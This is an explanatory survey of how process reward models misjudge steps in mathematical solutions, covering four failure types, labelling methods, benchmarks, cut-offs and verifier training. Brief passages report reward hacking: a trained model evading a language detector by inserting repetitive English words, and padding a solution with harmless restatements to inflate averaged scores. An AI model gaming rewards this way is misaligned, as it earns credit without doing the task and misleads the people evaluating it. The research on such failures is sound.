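# How process reward models misjudge steps in mathematical reasoning: over-criticism, error neglect, localisation bias and scoring bias

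## What a process reward model does and the four ways it misjudges a step

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution, usually to a mathematical problem. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions to the same problem, to steer a language model as it writes, and to train language models to reason better. Wrong scores harm all three uses. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) described four ways the scores can be wrong: a correct step gets a low score, a wrong step gets a high one, a step other than the faulty one gets the low score, or equally correct steps get very different scores.

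### Steps, solvers and scores

A language model usually writes out its working before it answers a mathematics problem. The model that writes the working is the solver, which research papers mostly call the policy model or the generator. A step is a piece of that working, in practice the text between two line breaks, which makes it a rough unit. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that some solvers broke lines so often that a single step held no complete thought, while others packed several arguments into one paragraph, so they had a language model divide every solution again into comparable steps before experts marked it.

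An outcome reward model, the simpler kind of scoring model, gives one score to a whole solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) took an outcome reward model's score from the last token of the solution (a token is a word or word fragment) and a PRM's scores from the last token of each step. A program can produce the training data for an outcome reward model by checking final answers, but a low score on a whole solution doesn't show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues argued that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from being told only that a solution failed. When they used each model to pick one solution out of 100 on recent science and mathematics exam questions, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model's 63.8%. The two models had learned from different data,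 but the PRM also did better when smaller models of both kinds learned from identical solutions.

An invented example shows what the scores look like. A rectangle is 7 cm wide and has a perimeter of 24 cm. What is its area?

| Step | What the solver wrote | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two widths take up 14 cm of the perimeter. | 0.96 |
| 2 | That leaves 10 cm, so the rectangle is 10 cm long. | 0.12 |
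| 3 | The area is 7 × 10 = 70 cm². | 0.09 |

The solver forgot in step 2 that the remaining 10 cm cover two sides. Each side is 5 cm long, so the correct area is 35 cm². A good outcome reward model would give this solution one low score. The process reward model's scores also show where the mistake is, because they drop at step 2.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe a common way of getting such a number out of a language model. A special marker follows each step, and at each marker the model computes a raw value for the word "Yes" and another for the word "No". The score is the share that falls to "Yes":

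score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Equal values give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "Yes" gives 0.88. The model processes text from left to right, so the score at a marker depends only on the problem and the steps written so far. This lets developers use a PRM in the middle of a solution, but it also means that the PRM has to score the first step without information about where it leads.

### What the labels mean

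A PRM learns from solutions whose steps already carry labels, and developers get these labels in three main ways.

Human marks are the most direct source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Monte Carlo labels need no human marker. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used eight continuations per step and defined two kinds of label. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach it.

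Labels can also come from a language model that reads the solution and judges each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, for this. More recently, *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. All these sources produce some wrong labels.

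The sources also differ in what a label means. A label from a human marker or a judge model shows whether the step was judged correct, while a Monte Carlo label shows whether the right answer is still likely from that point. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that judge whether a step is correct, and call a model that forecasts success a value model. In their view, developers who train a PRM on Monte Carlo labels mix the two.

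The rectangle example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose a model continues the solution eight times from the faulty step 2. In two of those attempts it checks the perimeter, notices that a 10 cm length is too long, and arrives at 35 cm². A human marker would label the step negative, but its soft label would be 0.25 and its hard label 1. The reverse happens on hard problems, where a correct opening step gets a label of 0 because the model that continues it never finishes the solution. That 0 may still accurately predict how that model will do from that step.

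Whether a score is a mistake depends on what the PRM was built to produce. A score of 0.5 on a correct step is poor if the PRM is meant to judge the step itself, but it may be accurate if the PRM is meant to estimate the chance of eventual success and the solver fails half the time from that point.

### From step scores to a chosen answer

Choosing between whole solutions requires one number per solution. Liu and colleagues compared three rules for producing it, which use the minimum, last or average step score. In the table above, the minimum and last scores are both 0.09 and the average is 0.39. Suppose the PRM had instead given step 3 a score of 0.80 because 7 × 10 does equal 70. The minimum would then be 0.12, the average 0.63 and the last score 0.80, so the same flawed solution would score very low or fairly high depending on the rule.

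Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are independent probabilities. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions. Five steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, and ten give 0.60. The choice hardly mattered for their own PRM, with 78.2% of test problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

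The sensible rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. The minimum and the product suit scores that rate each step separately, since one bad step is enough to spoil a solution. They suit forecasts of success less well, because each forecast already accounts for the earlier steps and the last one covers the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs with human or judge labels. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) likewise uses the last score for a PRM from the company Skywork that estimates success, and the minimum for one from Alibaba's Qwen team that looks for the first error.

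The average has a weakness of its own, which Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, put into a formula. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone inserts m further steps with an average score of s, the solution's score changes by

m / (k + m) × (s − r)

One harmless restatement with a score of 0.95 would lift the rectangle solution from 0.39 to 0.53 without repairing anything.

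A developer can use solution scores for **best-of-N**, in which the solver writes N complete solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This method is usually compared with **majority voting**, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Suppose five attempts at the rectangle produce the answer 70 three times, with scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the answer 35 twice, with scores of 0.85 and 0.90. Majority voting returns 70 and best-of-5 returns 35. A compromise between the two methods adds up the scores for each answer. The totals here are 0.45 for 70 and 1.75 for 35, so it also returns 35.

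**Beam search** uses the PRM earlier, while the solutions are still being written. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the solver writes N candidate first steps, the search keeps the N/M with the highest PRM scores, and the solver writes M continuations of each. With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four partial solutions and extends them into sixteen new ones. This repeats until the solutions are complete. A misjudged step does more harm here than in best-of-N, because a low score on a good step removes every solution that would have continued from it, rather than just one finished candidate.

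### The four failures

Liu and colleagues set out their taxonomy in an appendix, with printed solutions and the score of each step. Their terms, in the sense used from here on, are these:

- **Over-criticism**: a low score on a correct step.
- **Error neglect**: a high score on a step with a clear error.
- **Localisation bias**: a low score on a step other than the one where the decisive error occurs.
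- **Scoring bias**: different scores for equally correct steps, because of features such as their length in tokens.

Over-criticism and error neglect correspond to the two kinds of mistake in any yes-or-no test. Once a researcher sets a cut-off, say 0.5, the PRM accepts steps that score at or above it and rejects the rest. "Positive" in this field means "judged correct", so error neglect is a false positive, a wrong step that the PRM accepts, and over-criticism is a false negative, a correct step that it rejects.

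The match is loose because turning a score into a verdict requires a cut-off, and researchers choose different ones. The same score can therefore be a false negative in one study and a pass in another. In the published example of over-criticism, a correct simplification of a square root gets 0.53, which is low for a correct step but passes a cut-off of 0.5. When Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.

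A table of right and wrong verdicts cannot capture localisation bias, because it does not record position. Suppose a PRM gives the three rectangle steps 0.30, 0.85 and 0.80. With a cut-off of 0.5, it rejects the correct step 1 and accepts the faulty step 2. A tally would record a false negative and a false positive, just as if the two mistakes had occurred in unrelated solutions. It would not show that the PRM responded to a flawed solution with a low score but gave that score to the wrong step. Under the minimum rule the solution still scores 0.30, so best-of-N would probably reject it, as it should, but beam search could discard the correct first step. If the scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.70, every step would pass, and the tally would show a missed error but not that the lowest score had gone to a correct step.

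The error count also misses scoring bias, but for a different reason. This bias only appears when someone compares two steps that deserve the same score. For example, a PRM might give two correct versions of step 2 different scores, 0.95 for a terse line of arithmetic and 0.60 for a detailed explanation. Both scores pass the cut-off, so neither counts as an error. The preference doesn't reduce accuracy as long as both versions lead to the right answer. But if another solution in the pool is terse and wrong and scores 0.70, it ranks above the wordy correct one.

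The categories also overlap. To illustrate scoring bias, Liu and colleagues give two correct solutions to the same puzzle about bags of coins, whose final steps score 0.68 and 0.12. By any cut-off in use, a score of 0.12 on a correct step is also over-criticism, so anyone counting the four failures separately would have to decide which category such a step belongs in.

The evidence in the appendix is thin. It shows that each failure can happen, but not how often or in which models. It consists of six solutions to four problems: one for over-criticism, two for error neglect, one for localisation bias and two for scoring bias. Liu and colleagues state that the failures occur both on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which was absent from the PRMs' training data, and on MATH, a collection of competition problems that was part of it, but they give no frequencies for either.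 Their study covers seven PRMs, and the captions of the six examples do not identify which one produced the scores. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the 0.53 for the square root was a judgement of the step or a prediction of success.

### Measuring the failures

Measuring how often a PRM misjudges steps requires many solutions with known errors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because most steps in most solutions are correct. About 73% of the steps that people labelled for PRM800K are correct, so a PRM that accepted every step would score 73% on that data without finding a mistake. Researchers therefore report the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts, which falls with over-criticism, and the share of wrong steps that it rejects, which falls with error neglect. A PRM that accepted every step would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

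Most benchmarks go further and require a model to find the first error in a solution. Step 3 of the rectangle example shows why, since its multiplication is right but the length it uses is wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that the correctness of steps after a first mistake is debatable, so they score only whether a model identifies the earliest wrong step or, if no step is wrong, reports that there is none. A PRM's answer is the first step whose score falls below the cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the cut-off at 0.5. For some of the PRMs they compared, Zheng and colleagues used whichever value worked best on a set of grade-school problems.

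The summary figure is first-error F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and accuracy on flawless ones (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that finds the first error in 40% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of flawless ones gets an F1 of about 55%, ten points below the ordinary average of 65%. F1 here is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, which stays close to the lower one, so a PRM that accepts everything or rejects everything gets a poor F1. Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines precision and recall instead.

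First-error F1 is also stricter than single-step accuracy. If a PRM accepts 95% of correct steps and rejects 60% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent, it clears a flawless eight-step solution 66% of the time, because it has to accept every step. If a solution first goes wrong at step 5, the PRM has to accept four correct steps and then reject the fifth, which happens 49% of the time. These two accuracies give an F1 of about 56%. A low F1 can come from over-criticism, error neglect or misplaced blame, and telling them apart requires both accuracies and the positions of the wrong guesses.

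Researchers detect these failures with expert-marked solutions, planted errors, and paired rewrites of the same step or solution. Zheng and colleagues, for example, had experts mark solutions as solvers had written them, while Song, Su and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions for *PRMBench* (2025). Natural errors are closer to those a PRM has to judge in use, but experts have to find them first. Planted errors have a known type and location, but they may differ from the mistakes solvers make. Marked solutions and planted errors can both expose over-criticism, error neglect and misplaced blame.

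To test for scoring bias, researchers change the wording or arrangement of a step or solution without changing its correctness, then compare the scores before and after. Shihab and colleagues add redundant restatements, reorder steps that do not depend on each other, and insert words such as "clearly". A change in score is evidence of bias only if the rewrite is harmless, and some rewrites are not. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 and found faults in 1.1% of the rewrites that added confident wording, 3.6% of those that added restatements and 11.3% of those that reordered steps.

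## Over-criticism: a correct simplification of √242 scored 0.53

Liu and colleagues illustrate over-criticism with a short solution to an easy problem, simplifying √242. The solver factorises 242 as 2 × 11 × 11 and takes the repeated 11 outside the root to get 11√2.

| Line of the solution | PRM score |
|---|---|
| Opening line, which names the method | 0.90 |
| 242 = 2 × 121 = 2 × 11 × 11 | 0.88 |
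| √242 = √(2 × 11 × 11) | 0.84 |
| √(2 × 11 × 11) = 11√2 | 0.53 |
| The answer is 11√2 | 0.46 |

Every line is correct, yet the score drops by 0.31 at the simplification and falls again when the solver states the answer. These scores can't be justified as predictions that the solver will fail later, because by the fourth line the solver has the right answer and only needs to repeat it. A good PRM would score the last two lines close to 1, whether it judges steps or predicts success.

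The whole solution scores 0.46 under the minimum and last-score rules and 0.72 under the average. Best-of-N with the minimum rule would rank it below a wrong solution whose lowest step score was 0.50.

### The effect of the cut-off

With a cut-off of 0.5, this PRM accepts the simplification and rejects the final line, which only repeats it. With a cut-off of 0.7, it rejects both, and with 0.4 it accepts the whole solution. A researcher could therefore count one, two or no cases of over-criticism in the same five scores.

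Lowering the cut-off has a price. Suppose the same PRM gives scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.20 to three wrong steps in other solutions.

| Cut-off | Correct steps rejected (of 5) | Wrong steps accepted (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.4 removes two cases of over-criticism but adds two of error neglect. The ranking of the eight steps does not depend on the cut-off. The correct step scores higher in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong step.

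Best-of-N and beam search only compare scores, so a cut-off doesn't affect them, but the three pairs in the wrong order can worsen their results. A lower cut-off is enough to fix the verdicts of a PRM that scores all steps too low but ranks them well. When a PRM scores a correct step (0.46 here) below a wrong one (0.48), no cut-off classifies both correctly.

### How often PRMs reject correct steps

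*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures over-criticism and error neglect on 2,995 flawed solutions. It sorts reasoning into six patterns: restating a problem, splitting it into parts, gathering the relevant facts, deducing a conclusion, checking earlier work, and combining results. It defines 20 types of error within these patterns, such as leaving out a necessary sub-problem or overlooking a wrong conclusion while checking it.

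To build the benchmark, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite worked solutions so that each step was labelled with its pattern. They trained another language model on 19,000 of these examples and gave it problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. They kept a solution only if its answer was right and GPT-4o found no fault in any step. GPT-4o then planted an error of a chosen type in each solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded versions in which the error was implausible or of the wrong type, and kept 92.7%. Three people repeated this check on a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. The average solution has 8.7 steps, of which 3.0 are wrong.

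The results differ widely between models. The first four models in this table are PRMs, and the other four are general language models prompted to act as critics.

| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | All steps judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7 | 93.0 | 44.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 73.3 | 56.0 | 67.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3 | 35.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8 | 42.9 | 74.5 |
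| GPT-4o | 83.0 | 57.5 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 62.8 | 76.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9 | 63.1 | 76.8 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 69.0 | 78.0 |

Skywork-PRM-7B caught nearly all the wrong steps but rejected more than three quarters of the correct ones. Since most steps are correct, it did worse overall than random guessing. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was instead biased towards accepting steps, and so was every general model, though less strongly. Math-Shepherd tended to report errors earlier in a solution than they occurred, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of false alarms on early steps.

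Four of the benchmark's 20 error types are redundancies, such as an unnecessary sub-problem, so a PRM can lose marks for accepting a step that is true but unnecessary. The split also can't distinguish a PRM that scores every step too low from one that ranks steps badly.

Other data make a low-scoring PRM the more likely explanation for part of Skywork's result. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same PRM accepted 82.9% of flawless solutions to grade-school problems on ProcessBench, the expert-marked benchmark from Zheng and colleagues. If the PRM accepted each correct step independently with a probability of 22.7%, it would accept a flawless five-step solution less than once in a thousand attempts. The cut-off may account for some of the gap, since Zheng and colleagues tuned it on grade-school problems for some PRMs. The type of problem clearly matters too, because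 Skywork accepted only 31.9% of flawless solutions to ProcessBench's olympiad problems. One possible cause is Monte Carlo labels, which can mark a correct step on a hard problem as wrong.

### PRMs that write out a check

The PRMs described so far compute a score for a step without writing anything. GenPRM, which Zhao and colleagues developed, first writes an analysis of each step in words, followed by a short Python program that tests whatever a program can test. A computer runs the program and adds the output to the text. GenPRM then computes the probability of "Yes", as other PRMs do, and a cut-off of 0.5 turns that into a verdict. It can also repeat the check several times and average the scores.

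One of their printed cases shows why the program helps. A solver replaces cos 86° with sin 2°, although the correct value is sin 4°. GenPRM's written analysis marks the step correct because it wrongly takes 86 to be 90 minus 2. The program then compares the two values and reveals the error.

The training labels are also unusual. Zhao and colleagues start from Monte Carlo estimates of how often a model reaches the right answer, but they compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

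relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

They label a step correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. In the rectangle example, two of eight attempts succeeded after the faulty step 2, which gave it a hard label of 1. If six of eight succeed after the correct step 1, the ratio for step 2 is only 0.33, so its label becomes 0. On a hard problem, a correct step might leave the success rate unchanged at 10%. Its ratio is then 1, so it is labelled correct even though most attempts still fail.

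The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the example checks for training and judged the steps. If any of its judgements disagreed with the relative-progress labels, Zhao and colleagues discarded the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data, and they trained on the remaining 23,000 examples.

They trained another PRM on the same data without the written checks, to see what the checks add. The percentages below are averages over ProcessBench's four problem sets.

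| PRM (7 billion parameters) | Flawless solutions accepted | First errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, no written check | 75.9 | 49.7 |
| GenPRM, one check | 83.8 | 68.5 |
| GenPRM, eight checks averaged | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, no written check | 88.8 | 62.7 |

Written checks reduced both over-criticism and error neglect, which moving a cut-off cannot do. The share of flawless solutions that the PRM rejected fell from 24.1% to 16.2% with one check and to 10.7% with eight. Most of the benefit came from written reasoning rather than code. With eight checks averaged, the average first-error F1 was 78.8 for a version trained on written reasoning alone, 69.6 for one trained on code alone, and 80.5 for the full system.

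Qwen's PRM, which writes no checks, wrongly rejected fewer flawless solutions than GenPRM did with a single check, but GenPRM was better at finding errors. A larger GenPRM, with 32 billion parameters, did worse on flawless olympiad solutions, accepting 72.2% of them with one check, compared with 76.6% for the smaller version.

Checks also take computing time. GenPRM writes about 2,800 tokens to check one solution to a MATH problem, and eight times as many when it averages eight checks. Systems that write out their checks don't necessarily need much training data, however. *ThinkPRM*, a similar system in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), outperformed conventional PRMs after training on as few as 8,000 step labels. Outside mathematics, *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) found that running code improved GenPRM's step judgements on questions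 about tables, but that PRMs fine-tuned to use code checks were not robust on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Whether the reported faults are real

ProcessBench compares verdicts with expert marks and does not test the reasons given for them, so it can miss cases where a PRM rejects a flawed solution because of an invented fault. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a verifier, a model that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it. The verifier is meant to give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

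They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and learns from the reward each one earns. Provided that the output followed the required format, the reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its third step is wrong. A verifier that also gives 0, but blames a correct step, earns the full reward of 1. The formula penalises invented faults only in flawless proofs, where any score below 1 reduces the reward.

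Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports and trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. In the example, the verifier's reward falls from 1 to 0 if the only fault it reports is invented, and to 0.5 if it reports a real fault alongside an invented one.

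After this change, the average quality of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. This suggests that the extra training mainly improved the reasons in the reports and had little effect on the verdicts. Because the second model supplied both the training reward and the quality ratings, some of the gain may have come from the verifier learning to write what that model rates highly.

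The second model only examines faults that the verifier reports. Its instructions are to accept a report that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A missed error therefore lowers the verifier's reward only through the score. This division of labour also let Shao and colleagues label new proofs automatically. They had the verifier examine each proof many times, and counted a critical report as valid only if most of the second model's assessments confirmed it. If enough valid reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no critical report was valid, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training.

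A newer benchmark suggests that models still often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 proofs written by language models, at undergraduate and doctoral level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. When its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis, its score on invalid proofs fell to 55.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was more lenient, accepting 96.4% of valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of invalid ones, or 35.0% when its reasons also had to match.

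Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and rewarded it for reports that agreed with expert analysis. They had deliberately chosen difficult proofs for the training data, and many of these were flawed, so the verifier could learn to over-criticise and reject proofs too readily. They used the experts' suggestions to repair flawed proofs, had strong models check the repairs, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples.

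*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that checks for false alarms while the verifier is in use and needs no extra training. A language model rewrites a proof as small blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks them one at a time. A further pass reads all the objections and separates real errors from typos and harmless ambiguities, as strictly as the user chooses. On 200 competition proofs, the method found about 90% of the wrong steps, roughly as many as a model that judged the original proofs directly, and raised fewer false alarms.

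The way a developer combines repeated checks also affects the error rates. GenPRM averages its eight scores, which lowered both of its error rates. Kong and colleagues and Barkallah and colleagues accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Eight independent runs that each accept a valid proof 95% of the time will all accept it only 66% of the time. As Barkallah and colleagues point out, more runs can only add objections, so this rule reduces error neglect but increases over-criticism. The trade can be worthwhile when errors are subtle. The verifier from Kong and colleagues uses eight runs, and on proofs kept out of its training it still had a better balance of the two error rates than GPT-5.5.

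### Is over-criticism the safer error?

Over-criticism is arguably tolerable because the solver can replace a good solution that a PRM rejects, whereas a wrong solution with a high score may become the final answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues similarly that, in training, wrongly accepted answers lead more directly than wrongly rejected ones to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without solving the task. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic research with AI agents, also treats missed errors as the greater danger. The checking model in that project produced false alarms about mismatched conventions and requests for needless generality. A person had to sort through these, but an error that both the proposing and checking models missed could pass unnoticed.

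Resampling works well when rejections of correct steps are fairly rare and independent. If a search discards a solution as soon as one step scores below the cut-off, and the PRM's mistakes are independent, a correct eight-step solution passes 46% of the time at Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's acceptance rate of 90.8% per correct step. Two or three correct attempts are then usually enough for one to pass. At Skywork-PRM-7B's rate of 22.7%, about one in 140,000 passes. A search that keeps the highest-ranked steps avoids this problem if all the scores are low, but it still discards correct steps that rank below wrong ones.

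Resampling helps much less when a PRM's mistakes are not independent, which is often the case. For example, if a PRM marks down every step in which a solver goes back and corrects itself, a new attempt with the same correction will also get a low score. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme version of such a bias in training, with a verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. After a delay, both could improve at the task because some correct answers still earned a reward. When a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, a model gets no reward to learn from in that area.

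The claim that wrongly accepted answers do more harm in training is also unsettled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same problem. Verifier errors shrink the learning signal by a factor of

1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

Both errors count equally in this formula. The formula applies to whole answers, but the step figures from *Socratic-PRMBench* give a rough idea of its effect. The factor would be 0.34 for Qwen's PRM and 0.16 for Skywork's, even though Skywork's accepts far fewer wrong steps. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) do not show that wrongly accepted answers are inherently more harmful than wrongly rejected ones either.

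Over-criticism does the least harm on easy problems, where a solver produces many correct solutions and enough remain after some are rejected. On hard problems, correct solutions are scarce, and PRMs reject a larger share of them. With a single check, GenPRM wrongly rejected 6% of flawless solutions to grade-school problems and 23% of those to olympiad problems.

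## Error neglect: a wrong sine ratio scored 0.90

Liu and colleagues illustrate error neglect with a triangle DEF that has a right angle at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7. The problem asks for the length of DE. The sine of an angle is the length of the opposite side divided by that of the hypotenuse, the side opposite the right angle. Here the hypotenuse is DF, so 0.7 = 7/DF and DF = 10. Pythagoras's theorem then gives DE = √(10² − 7²) = √51, or about 7.14. The solver mistakes DE for the hypotenuse and answers 10.

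| Line of the solution | PRM score |
|---|---|
| Opening line, which restates the task | 0.99 |
| The right angle is at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Sine is opposite over hypotenuse, so sin D = EF/DE | 0.90 |
| 0.7 = 7/DE | 0.97 |
| DE = 7/0.7 = 10 | 0.99 |
| The length of DE is 10 | 0.99 |

The third line defines the sine correctly and then misapplies the definition. A reader can spot the mistake from the line before, which puts the right angle at E, so DE cannot be the hypotenuse. The answer also fails a simple check, since sin D would be about 0.57 if the two sides that meet at the right angle were 7 and 10 long.

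The whole solution scores 0.90 under the minimum rule, 0.97 under the average and 0.99 under the last-score rule. The wrong line gets the lowest of the six scores, but only by a small margin. A cut-off of 0.95 would catch it. If the same PRM scored the √242 solution, though, that cut-off would reject every line in that solution, since the highest score there was 0.90.

### Correct deductions from a false premise

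The last three lines follow correctly from the third, since DE would be 10 if sin D were EF/DE. Whether their high scores are mistakes depends on what the PRM is meant to judge. If it checks only whether each line follows from the earlier ones, it should accept all three, and its only mistake is the 0.90 for the third line. If it checks whether each line is true, it should reject all four lines from the third onwards. If it predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer, its earlier scores might allow for a later correction, but 0.99 is wrong for a finished solution with the wrong answer.

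ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error, so this solution would count as one miss. But PRMBench, Song and colleagues' benchmark of planted errors, can label a whole run of steps as wrong, including some that are true.

One solution in PRMBench has to compute a product of four terms such as 1 + cos(π/8). The solver correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines, but then mistakenly uses a formula for the sum of sines. PRMBench labels eight consecutive steps as wrong. One of them falsely replaces the sine of 45° with 1. Another quotes the sum formula, which is a true identity, and a third correctly notes that using the formula has not helped. The eighth gives the right answer, 1/8, without deriving it. Math-Shepherd scored the first seven between 0.64 and 0.79 and only the last one low, at 0.36. Some of those high scores clearly show error neglect, while others reflect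 a disagreement about what counts as a wrong step.

### Which planted errors PRMs miss

Song and colleagues started from fully correct solutions in PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a chosen type of error. They discarded rewrites with the wrong format. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the rest and judged more than 92% of the changes to be plausible errors of the intended type. The resulting benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. Solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

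The test cases fall into three groups. "Simplicity" covers redundant and circular steps. "Soundness" covers false statements, contradictions, rules borrowed from the wrong setting, and false claims stated with great confidence. "Sensitivity" covers missing conditions and subtle traps. It also includes alternative correct solutions, which a PRM should accept. For each type of error, the table shows the share of wrong steps that three models caught.

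| Error type | Example from the benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Repeats a division already done | 3.5 | 5.4 | 70.4 |
| Circular reasoning | Assumes the answer is 2, then derives 2 | 16.3 | 22.8 | 66.2 |
| False statement | Adds a 10% fee that the problem never mentions | 43.3 | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Contradiction | Uses x² = x − 1 after showing x² = x + 1 | 37.6 | 54.5 | 74.3 |
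| Rule from the wrong setting | Replaces x³ with the cube root of x | 39.1 | 58.7 | 80.4 |
| Overconfident false claim | "Corrects" 1,250 to 12,500 | 60.5 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| Missing condition | Ignores that x − 3 cannot be negative under a square root | 18.1 | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| Subtle trap | Applies the mean value theorem to a vector function | 37.3 | 44.3 | 39.3 |
| All wrong steps | | 30.6 | 38.7 | 58.2 |

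The two PRMs almost never reject redundant steps and seldom reject circular steps or steps with missing conditions. They are better at detecting plainly false numbers. The mistake in the sine solution is closest to a contradiction, because the ratio conflicts with the definition in the same line. The smaller PRM detected 37.6% of contradictions.

This PRM accepts false mathematics less often than its overall detection rate of 30.6% suggests, because, as on *Socratic-PRMBench*, it loses some marks for accepting steps that are true but redundant. Redundant and circular steps make up a little over a quarter of the wrong steps. Without them, the PRM's detection rate rises to about 38% and GPT-4o's falls to about 55%, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 16. The PRM still misses most of the remaining errors. GPT-4o may also have an advantage, since it planted the errors itself.

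Some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, were also worse at catching errors that came early in a solution than those that came late. Commercial general models did about equally well at every position.

PRMBench's overall metric, PRMScore, combines two standard F1 scores, calculated from precision and recall, one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying wrong steps. The published results match a simple average of the two. The best PRM, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 68.2, and the best general models, OpenAI's o1-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model, scored 68.8. Three volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 solutions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the newest general models would perform.

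The reported rates can also depend heavily on the setup. In one PRMBench table, Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 30.1% of correct steps and rejects 79.7% of wrong ones. In another, it accepts 88.5% of correct steps and rejects 42.7% of wrong ones. A different cut-off could produce this difference.

### A lean towards acceptance

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the following PRMBench results to argue that PRMs systematically give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps.

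| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.36 | 30.66 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29 | 50.89 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25 | 73.92 |

Four of the five models are biased towards accepting steps. GenPRM, which writes out a check of each step, is biased towards rejecting them and rejects nearly half of the correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues describe the bias towards acceptance as common to PRMs with and without written checks, but GenPRM is an exception in their own figures.

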